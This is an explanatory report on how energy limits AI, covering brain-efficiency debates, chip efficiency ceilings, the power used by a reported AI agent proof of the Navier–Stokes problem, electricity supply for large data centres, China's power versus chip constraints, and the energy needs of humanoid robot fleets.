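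The wire model did worse in a contest held to check Cannell's argument, as Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports. One winning entrant calculated that 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.00005 pJ per bit per millimetre, some 200 times below the lowest figure Cannell thought possible. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who also won, objected that a short wire on a chip rises to its new voltage all at once, so the signal isn't copied from one nanometre to the next and doesn't use energy for each copy. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

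The physicist Jess Riedel thinks the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to send about five bits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020).

Still, I think the weaker claim holds up better than the argument for it. Ho and colleagues calculated a ceiling without using Cannell's wire model, and one of them, Ege Erdil, won a prize for criticising Cannell. Their ceiling still limits conventional chips to about 200 times the H100's efficiency and 6 to 60 times the brain's operations per joule, well short of a million.

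Better chips are also only one way to improve an AI. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes doubts that the dispute over wires matters for AI risk at all. In an earlier exchange with Cannell, Byrnes listed better code, more training and more chips as faster routes to a more capable system. A developer could use all of these even if its chips never became more efficient.

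### A data centre need not live on 20 watts

Another reply is that the brain is efficient but this may not matter. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, the forum user Vaniver compared brains and computers with birds and planes. A bird flies far on few calories, but a plane crosses the Atlantic faster by burning cheap fuel. The brain evolved when food was scarce and cooling was difficult, whereas a computer's owner can add 200 W of power for almost nothing.

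Cannell largely agreed. He had estimated that 1,000 AI agents of about human ability would need 1,000 graphics chips and 1 MW of power, or 1 kW per agent. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year per agent, and renting the hardware would bring the total to between $5,000 and $20,000. Another commenter said $2,000 a year was negligible for such a machine, and Cannell conceded that energy probably wasn't a tight constraint on the first such machines.

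Running faster also takes more power. By Cannell's figures, a machine with the brain's circuits would draw 10 W at the brain's speed and 10 MW at a million times that speed. A data centre can easily supply 10 MW. Removing the heat is harder, because a brain-sized object giving off that much would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. The builder would have to spread the machine out, which lengthens the wires and slows it down.

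Cannell also argues that in the longer term, as other gains run out, energy should become a larger share of the cost of computing, either because factories learn to make chips more cheaply or because chips stay useful for longer. Ho and colleagues put the 2023 price of an H100 at $30,000 and the cost of electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000, so a lower price or a longer life would raise electricity's share.

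| Case | Chip | Electricity | Electricity's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 price, five years of use | $30,000 | $3,000 | 9% |
| 2023 price, 15 years of use | $30,000 | $9,000 | 23% |
| A tenth of the price, five years of use | $3,000 | $3,000 | 50% |
| Free chip, five years of use | $0 | $3,000 | 100% |

Even if chips were free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. Any further drop in cost would have to come from cheaper electricity or more efficient chips, and efficiency has an upper limit. This limits how cheap AI can become, but buyers are already willing to pay today's price.

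### The energy behind the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the energy this took. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and they produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

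OpenAI did not publish the power use, so the following figures are only illustrative. They use Cannell's 1 kW per agent as the middle case and assume that all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours.

| Assumed power per agent | Total power | Energy over 88 hours | Cost at 10 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 W | 1 MW | 88 MWh | $8,800 |
| 1 kW | 10 MW | 880 MWh | $88,000 |
| 10 kW | 100 MW | 8,800 MWh | $880,000 |

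In the middle case, a 1 GW power station would produce the energy in 53 minutes. That is roughly what ten Americans use in a year, counting both fuel and electricity.

The number of tokens the agents wrote on this problem, about 130 billion, provides a check. At 2.8 joules each, the earlier figure for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, writing them would have taken about 100 MWh, or about 1,000 MWh for a model ten times as large. Reading would add to both figures, since the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and could consult a stored copy of the internet. But OpenAI moved many agents over from other problems partway through, so fewer than 10,000 may have been running at the start.

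The dollar cost provides a second check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, and $88,000 of electricity is a little over 1% of that.

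In a smaller run, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. At 1 kW each, they used 5 MWh, or $500 of electricity.

These estimates exclude the energy used to train the model, which is probably much larger but which OpenAI can spread over everything the model does. They also concern mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Stiefel and Coggan had already set aside chess and text-writing as limited domains, and could say the same of proofs. But even with its arithmetic corrected, their method implies that a single human-level mind would need 81 TW, and a system that solved a problem mathematicians had worked on for some 90 years probably used less than a millionth of that power.

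### How much room is left

Conventional chips in 2026 perform 2 to 4 trillion operations per joule, and their estimated ceiling is 70 to 145 times higher. If efficiency keeps improving at the current 40% a year, chips would reach that ceiling in 13 to 15 years. Because the ceiling is uncertain, it could take as few as 8 years or as many as 20.

Some progress also doesn't show up in operations per joule. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The same amount of computation therefore supported nearly twice as much agent work as a year earlier, and a ceiling on operations per joule doesn't directly limit these gains.

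The physical argument holds only as a limit on how many AIs can run at once. According to a comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), a world power supply of 5 TW could run 250 million human-level AIs at 20 kW each. At 1 kW each, the same supply would run 5 billion, and at the chip ceiling perhaps a hundred times more. Each number is a true limit for a given efficiency, but all of them leave far more than enough power for one very capable system, or even ten thousand.

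Energy matters more for growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency is improving 1.4-fold a year, so the power needed to run each new batch of chips grows about 1.8-fold. If efficiency stopped improving, the same growth in computing would require 2.5-fold growth in that power every year, and new power stations to supply it.

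## Electricity for AI data centres

The largest AI data centres now draw more than a gigawatt each, and companies want to build them faster than grids usually grow. The extent to which electricity supply limits AI depends on how long builders must wait for power and how much they can pay to get it sooner.

### From the grid to the chip

A large data centre connects to the high-voltage grid because delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, which reduces the energy the wires lose as heat. At 345,000 volts, a common level for American transmission lines, a gigawatt needs about 1,700 amps in each of three wires, compared with 1.2 million amps at 480 volts, a common level inside large buildings.

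Transformers lower the voltage in stages, first at a substation and again near the servers. Switchgear, a set of heavy-duty switches, cuts off any part of the system that develops a fault. If the grid fails, batteries immediately supply power for the few minutes that backup generators need to start. Power supplies in the server racks convert the alternating current to direct current, and small converters beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt.

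Modern data centres remove heat from servers by pumping a liquid coolant through metal plates. The coolant passes the heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

Engineers call the power that goes to the computing equipment "IT power". According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a whole site needs at its peak about 1.2 times its IT power if Google or Amazon runs it, and about 1.4 times otherwise. Epoch AI also estimates that the AI chips take about 40% of a site's power. With a multiplier of 1.3, a site that draws 100 MW would divide it like this:

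| Use | Power |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 40 MW |
| Other computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches | 37 MW |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 23 MW |

Even perfect cooling would therefore free less than a quarter of the power. The chips' share is uncertain, though. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives 50% to 60% for the largest operators' data centres. A chip rated at 1 kW needs 2.5 kW of site capacity on Epoch AI's figure but 1.7 to 2 kW on Ritchie's, so estimates of AI's total power can differ by a third for the same number of chips.

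### How much power AI uses

The estimate of 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025 depends on that share. Epoch AI added up the rated power of all the AI chips that the major makers had sold, about 12 GW, and multiplied that total by 2.5.

The total has grown since. Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 it tracked in September 2026 held 44% of the world's AI computing. If the 99 hold about half, the world's AI data centre capacity is around 40 GW. Such sites typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so the 99 would consume 107 to 143 terawatt-hours a year.

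Ostrovsky estimates that AI uses a few percent of American electricity, well below air conditioning at 12%. The growth in AI's electricity use is more unusual than its current level, and is clearest at the largest sites.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW |
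| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW |

These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company documents, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

According to Epoch AI, the power record for a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. Each year, power therefore grows 2.3-fold and computing 3.3-fold. Computing per watt rises by about 40% a year, which matches the rate at which chips have been improving.

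Sites already under construction may not keep up this pace. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's present size, it would be over 4,000 MW by then. But Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started, and work on the largest site of 2028 may not have begun. Colossus 2 went from land clearing in February 2025 to 946 MW by June 2026.

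Forecasts for 2030 have risen too. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, published *Scaling Intelligence*. Latitude Media reports that training a leading model then took 100 to 150 MW. Ostrovsky's figures, which Epoch AI published eleven months later, are about twice as high.

| Projection for 2030 | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
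| Largest training run | Over 4 GW | 10 GW |
| AI data centres in the United States | Over 50 GW | 100 GW |
| AI data centres worldwide | Over 100 GW | Not given |

These projections all extend current trends, so they describe what companies would want if nothing constrained them. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. Anthropic expects the American AI sector to need at least 50 GW as early as 2028.

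### The case that power holds AI back

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes electricity as the tightest limit on American computing capacity, ahead of chips and data. Much of the evidence for this view concerns growth rates. Since 2000, power to data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year and American grid capacity by 2%, according to an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, reported in Arshad's *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Fortune, 2026).

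Data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so a 19% rise in their use takes up just under 1% of the grid, or half of the capacity the grid adds in a year. If those rates continue, data centres would take nearly 11% of capacity by 2030, and their growth would then use up everything the grid adds. Howden calculates that to hold their share at 5%, data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid by 2030, and considers that unlikely.

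Equipment is scarce as well. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's research institute DRI, reports that buyers wait four or five years for a transformer, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. Gas turbines are even harder to get. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that makers have sold out and that a new customer's first delivery slot is after 2030. Some buyers sell their places in the queue. In one deal, the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% with all costs included, to get a turbine years sooner.

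Applicants for a grid connection wait in a separate queue. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand and tells the applicant what any upgrades would cost, and the applicant can then pay or drop out. According to Works in Progress, power plants that signed a connection agreement in 2023 had requested it a median of 34 months earlier, and construction came after the signing.

The queue is slow partly because joining it costs little. Developers file the same project in several places to see where it would be cheapest, and applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. When an applicant withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it, because those studies were based on upgrades that nobody will now pay for. One 242 MW wind farm's share of the upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it was already running. In October 2025, data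 centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, whose highest demand ever was 85.9 GW. Most will probably never be built, but the operator can't easily tell which.

Voters have become another obstacle. On 3 November 2026 they rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and a survey that summer found that 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area. Many people fear higher bills, and a Cornell University study described by Arshad partly supports that fear. It found that data centres across four grids paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. They also raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas.

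The evidence on household prices is more mixed. Ostrovsky cites a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, which found that between 2020 and 2025, prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average. A large customer can lower everyone's bills if the existing wires have room for it, because it shares the fixed costs. But bills rise if the utility has to build new lines and charges all its customers for them. As the spare room fills up, the Cornell result may become more typical.

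Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, told Fortune that she expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to take longer than the one to two years their developers plan for.

### What electricity costs next to the chips

A gigawatt running for a year is 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $60 each, that is about $526 million.

A data centre costs far more than the electricity it uses. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site had cost $35.8 billion by June 2026, when it had 946 MW of IT power. That is roughly $38 billion per gigawatt, or $7.6 billion a year before interest if the chips and buildings last five years. With cooling, a gigawatt of IT power needs about 1.3 GW of supply, and that electricity costs $683 million a year at full use.

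| Price of electricity | Electricity per year | Site per year | Electricity's share | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 per MWh | $0.7 billion | $7.6 billion | 8% | – |
| $120 per MWh | $1.4 billion | $7.6 billion | 15% | 8% |
| $180 per MWh | $2.1 billion | $7.6 billion | 21% | 17% |

If a finished site sits without power for one month, its owner loses about $630 million worth of the equipment's working life, nearly as much as a year's electricity costs.

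This is why Epoch AI expects companies to pay extra for power rather than leave chips idle. Holbrook and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that a power plant for a gigawatt site costs about $5 billion. They write that the site can bring in $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models, enough to repay the plant in 20 days.

That revenue figure must be close to a best case. If all the world's AI data centres earned revenue at that rate, the industry would take in trillions of dollars a year, far more than it does. SemiAnalysis also sells its research to companies in this market. But even at a tenth of that revenue, $10 billion a year, each month of delay would lose $830 million in sales, so paying an extra $5 billion for a power plant would make sense if it started running more than six months sooner.

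### On-site gas

Most companies that don't want to wait for the grid burn natural gas on their own land. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power, because the generators are on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI sites, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Only about 3 GW of American data-centre capacity will be running this way by the end of the year.

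Buyers have responded to the turbine shortage by ordering other kinds of generators. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 MW each, for a total of over 2.1 GW. The IT equipment needs 1.4 GW, and the rest covers cooling and spare capacity. Utilities seldom want these engines, so AI companies face less competition for them. Engine makers are also expanding faster than turbine makers. INNIO, which builds the Shackelford County engines, plans to expand from 3.5 GW of engines a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030. Twenty-two manufacturers now have large off-grid orders from data centres, up from 12 a year ago.

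On-site gas turbines can get a data centre running very quickly. xAI could initially draw only 8 MW from the grid at its first Memphis site, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. For Colossus 2, it put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where they could run as "temporary" equipment for up to 12 months without an air permit. The first 239 MW of computing was running less than eight months after work on the land began.

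The speed depended on the regulator's consent, which is disputed. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued over the Mississippi turbines, and in May the NAACP asked a court to shut them down immediately. According to Cleanview, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. By then, Mississippi had approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW.

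Oracle is developing Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, for OpenAI. Under federal rules, a simple gas plant that could emit 250 tons of any one pollutant in a year needs a full review, which can take years. Even with good pollution controls, about 260 MW of gas generation is enough to reach that threshold. The developers therefore applied for two separate plants and promised to limit how much each one runs. One of them could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and they asked for a cap of 248.9 tons.

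The state's environment department said it couldn't enforce limits so close to the threshold, and the developers lowered them to 245 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developers switched in April 2026 from turbines to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. In August the state's supreme court put the new permit on hold.

Jupiter's gas is also late. The pipeline was due to open on 15 August 2026 but still had no approved route on that date. Its builder now says February 2027, while Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May, eight or nine months after the original date. Another campus, in Hubbard, Texas, has applied to run 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW.

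A site without a grid connection must also keep its own power supply steady. The chips in a training run compute at the same time and then wait for data at the same time, so the site's power demand rises and falls with them. At xAI's first Colossus site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these wear out the shafts of turbine generators, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb them. On a normal grid, the spinning mass of hundreds of generators automatically absorbs much of this variation.

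### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power with batteries needs no pipeline and no air permit. In Sparks, Nevada, the data-centre company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data centre since June 2025 on 12 MW of panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the data centre was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate, it would be down for about 70 hours a year, compared with about six hours for an average American grid connection.

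A site that draws 1 GW around the clock uses 24 GWh a day. With the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day, it would need 4.8 GW of panels before any losses, covering about 22 square kilometres. It would also need 14 GWh of batteries to get through 14 hours of darkness and weak light. Works in Progress gives a price for large batteries that comes to $325 per kilowatt-hour, so the storage would cost about $4.6 billion, nearly as much as the gas plant, and would still run out on the second cloudy day.

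Gas generators could supply power on cloudy days, and the combined system would burn much less fuel than gas alone, but it would cost more and take more land. A company that can spend $38 billion on the site could afford it, but would have to find the land in a sunny place and accept a more complicated system.

### Switching off at the peak

A cheaper option is for data centres to use the grid's spare capacity and disconnect at peak demand. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Works in Progress cites a calculation that grids covering most of the United States could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new customers disconnected for 22 hours a year (0.25% of the time). That is most of the demand Ostrovsky projects for American AI data centres in 2030.

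The data centre could keep working on battery power during disconnections, none of which would last more than a few hours. A four-hour battery costs about $1,300 per kilowatt, or $1.7 billion for a site that draws 1.3 GW, which is under 5% of the cost of the site.

Ostrovsky remarks that if flexibility were easy, data centres would already be doing it. It is difficult partly because operators design their sites to run without interruption. Most connection rules also assume that each customer may draw its full power even when the grid is most strained, so a promise to switch off doesn't always get a data centre connected sooner. The 76 GW is also a total across many regions, and a company can use only the part near its own site.

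Texas has begun to write such promises into its approvals. In two recent cases, it let a data centre take power directly from an existing power station on condition that the data centre cuts demand or switches to backup within 30 minutes when the grid operator asks. Builders are also becoming more willing to accept interruptions. Microsoft chose a site in Atlanta with a very reliable grid supply and left out the on-site generators and backup batteries for its AI chips.

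### Training one model at several sites

The largest American power station can generate about 7 GW, so a 10 GW training run would be hard to supply in one place, but it can be split across several sites. Each site holds a copy of the model, works through its own share of the training data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then exchange and combine these changes so that all the copies stay the same.

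Distance is a smaller problem than the amount of data. Sending data through 5,000 km of optical fibre adds only about 25 milliseconds. But one set of changes to a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, comes to 16 trillion bits, which takes 1.6 seconds to send over a link that carries 10 trillion bits a second. Developers can send the changes less often or compress them, at some risk of slower learning.

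Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10 GW training run spread across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first, because one large site is simpler to run. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes splitting a 10 GW run into ten blocks of one gigawatt each. The largest sites have already reached one gigawatt.

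Spreading the work across sites avoids the limits of a single power station or local grid, but the total demand stays the same. Answering users' questions is even easier to spread, because any site with spare power can produce each answer.

### Whether delivery or generation is short

The idle capacity in Texas supports the view in Works in Progress that connections are scarcer than electricity. The cost of congestion also supports it. Congestion occurs when a cheap power plant can't sell its output because the lines are full, and a more expensive plant near the customers has to run instead. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost American grids $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

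Some grid operators expect to run short of generation. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, from Chicago to New Jersey, couldn't buy enough future capacity in 2025 to meet its projected demand. The Texas operator forecasts a shortage in the summer of 2028. Both shortfalls are in the few hours of highest demand, so data centres that could use less power in those hours would help a lot.

Works in Progress also blames the queue for part of PJM's shortage. Many gigawatts of renewable projects have waited there for five years or more. It calculates that if 30% of them had connected, PJM's 2025 capacity auction would have cost 63% less than the $14.7 billion that suppliers paid. It proposes auctioning places in a fast track, so that developers with serious projects could pay to move ahead of those with speculative ones.

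That would probably help, though less quickly than the argument implies. Most projects in the queue are still only plans, and a developer who got approval tomorrow would still have to wait four or five years for a transformer. Delivery is the tighter limit in that the country has plenty of fuel, sunlight and idle power stations. Natural gas, for example, is plentiful in the ground but late in reaching Project Jupiter.

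### China has the power but not the chips

China should be ahead in AI if energy were the main limit. Fortune (2025) reported that the technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there regarded energy as a solved problem. An analyst cited by the Delaware Valley Journal says China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) also judge that China leads in energy, but put the G7 countries and their partners far ahead in semiconductors.

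The electronics company Huawei owns one of China's largest AI data centres, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's computing capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By the same measure, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.1 million in June, so Horinger had about 7% as much capacity.

| | Horinger, August 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Horinger as a share |
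|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (H100 equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 41% |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |

Horinger has less than a fifth of Colossus 2's power and does less than half as much computing per megawatt because Huawei's chips are less efficient. By late 2026 Colossus 2 had grown to about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, leaving Horinger with between 5% and 6% as much computing capacity.

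The site was slow to build despite its abundant power. Work on the land began in October 2023, and the first building opened 20 months later with 42 MW. Only about 76% of the server racks in the surrounding district have equipment in them, so some of the space and power there is unused for lack of chips, or perhaps customers.

The shortage of chips comes largely from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States sold China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029.

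Those three million chips would draw about 2 GW, or roughly 5 GW including servers and cooling. China added 54 GW of coal and gas plants in 2024, so about a tenth of that year's new fossil capacity could run them.

China's case shows that plentiful power isn't enough to lead in AI. Power still matters in the United States, where companies can buy chips by the million and then run short of electricity. Cheap power also helps China somewhat by letting it run inefficient chips at little extra cost. At Horinger's efficiency, matching Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100 equivalents would take about 2.3 GW of IT power, which China could supply if it had the chips.

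### How much time the shortages are costing

The wait for a grid connection overstates the delay to a data centre if the company can generate its own power sooner. A company that faces a 55-month wait for the grid but installs gas engines in 15 months loses at most 15 months, and less if it needed most of that time to put up the building anyway.

For the whole industry, the lost time depends on how far capacity falls short of what companies would otherwise have built and on how fast it is growing:

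months lost = doubling time × log₂(capacity wanted ÷ capacity built)

Suppose capacity doubles every year, roughly the rate Ostrovsky gives for data centres' power needs. If capacity ends up 20% below what companies wanted, they are about four months behind. A shortfall of a third puts them seven months behind, and a shortfall of half puts them a year behind.

The size of the shortfall is hard to estimate. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data-centre capacity planned in the United States for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, but SemiAnalysis disputes claims of this kind. Even if 6 GW were lost, and all of it was for AI, the world would have about 40 GW of AI capacity instead of 46, a delay of two to three months. The true shortfall could be larger, because companies don't announce sites they already know they can't power. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger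 clusters if it could get the energy.

Power shortages have probably set the industry back by three to six months so far, and individual projects by up to about a year. Epoch AI similarly expects delays of months rather than years. The estimate is also consistent with the size of the largest site, which has kept doubling every ten months despite problems with grids and turbines.

The next few years look harder. If American AI data centres draw about 30 GW now, reaching 100 GW by the end of 2030 means adding more than 17 GW every year. The whole country connected about 43 GW of generation of all kinds in 2024. Growth would also be slower than today, with demand taking over two years to double, so a given shortfall would cause a longer delay. Ending 2030 with 70 GW instead of 100 would put the industry about 14 months behind.

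If all of them were installed, the gas engines, turbines and fuel cells already on order would nearly cover the increase. With the same proportion of spares as OpenAI has in Shackelford County, these 75 GW of generators could supply data centres drawing about 65 GW. Most of the equipment still needs a permit, a pipeline and a crew to install it, and a local vote or a court ruling can delay any of these for longer than it takes to build an engine.

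## Energy for robot fleets and self-expanding industry

A working humanoid robot uses less power than a kettle, so powering one robot, or a warehouse full of them, is easy. It could become harder if companies made hundreds of millions of robots, or if robots and automated factories built more of themselves.

### How many humanoids the world makes

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a study for Epoch AI. Output had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière put little trust in that trend, because it starts from very small numbers and most buyers want a humanoid for research or publicity, not work.

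Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives the count from IDC, a market-research firm, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three others. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites the highest count, from Zhang Feng, the head of a Chinese industry body.

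| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| A Chinese robot alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone |
| Zhang Feng | Over 40,000 from China alone |

The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid, but even the lowest count for six months is higher than Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025. Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast of China's humanoid shipments for 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, as Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. If 50,000 humanoids worked around the clock at an average of 500 W, they would draw 25 MW, about 2% of the IT power at Colossus 2.

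### What holds production back

The scarcest part of a humanoid is the reducer, a precise gearbox between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer lowers the speed and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

Denain and Rivière compared the parts in a fairly simple humanoid with the world's yearly output of each part. Their robot needs six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry a lot of weight, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. That would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025, if nobody else bought any. The battery figure in the table is their estimate of yearly battery production, 2 billion kWh, divided by 2.3 kWh per robot.

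| Part | Humanoids a year that world output could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers (often used in elbows) | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers (for wrists and fingers) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |
| Batteries | 870 million |

Engineering and investment limit the output of reducers, which should rise. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, but factories can make them without the clean rooms that chips require. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. Dexterous hands would use up some of the gain. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers.

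Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take under a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant.

Past surges in demand give some idea of how fast robot production could grow. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. If a similar surge in demand for robots began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

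### Batteries and electricity for a large fleet

Ten million humanoids with 2.3 kWh packs need 23 million kWh of batteries, about 1% of the world's annual battery production. Their electricity is as easy to supply as their batteries. The table is based on the assumptions that each robot draws an average of 500 W over the year and that the world generates about 32,000 TWh of electricity a year.

| Humanoids | Average power | Electricity per year | Share of world generation | Batteries, as a share of one year's output |
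|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25 MW | 0.2 TWh | Under 0.001% | 0.006% |
| 10 million | 5 GW | 44 TWh | 0.14% | 1.2% |
| 1 billion | 500 GW | 4,380 TWh | 14% | 115% |

Charging losses would raise the electricity use of a billion robots to about 5,000 TWh a year, and running their planning in data centres would add another 25–50%. The total also depends on how hard the robots work. Optimus Gen 2 seems to average 1,150 W while moving, and at that power a billion robots would use about 10,000 TWh a year, nearly a third of the world's electricity generation.

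A billion humanoids would use a lot of electricity, but nobody could build them all at once. Adding 10 million a year would raise demand by 5 GW each year. Even at a quarter of full output, the 429 GW of power plants that China connected in 2024 could run more than 200 million humanoids.

Batteries may be a bigger problem than electricity at this scale, because they wear out. A robot that averages 500 W uses 12 kWh a day from its battery, which is more than five full discharges of a 2.3 kWh pack. Cells that last 1,400 cycles would need replacing after about nine months. A billion robots would use up 3.1 billion kWh of batteries a year, 1.5 times what the world now makes. Owners could avoid most of these replacements by using heavier cells that last several times as long, or by plugging in robots that work in one place.

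Drones need even less. Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 300 to 500 million a year by the end of 2030. If 500 million drones like the small one in the earlier example each hovered for an hour a day, they would use 30 TWh a year, about 0.1% of the world's electricity.

Robots take energy to build as well as to run. Steel takes about 13 megajoules per kilogram to produce and aluminium about 76, while motors and electronics take more. At an assumed average of 200 megajoules per kilogram, a 70 kg humanoid would take about 3.9 MWh to build, a little less than it uses in a year of work. Building 10 million a year would take an average of 4.4 GW.

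### The industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build robots. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen once machines can do all physical work. Robot factories would make more robots, which would build more factories. Factories that depend on human workers can't speed up production this way, because they can't manufacture more workers.

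Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and the number of robots initially doubles in about a year. As production grows, each robot becomes cheaper and quicker to make, so the number doubles faster. In the last stage, very small machines build things atom by atom, and the doubling time could fall to days or weeks.

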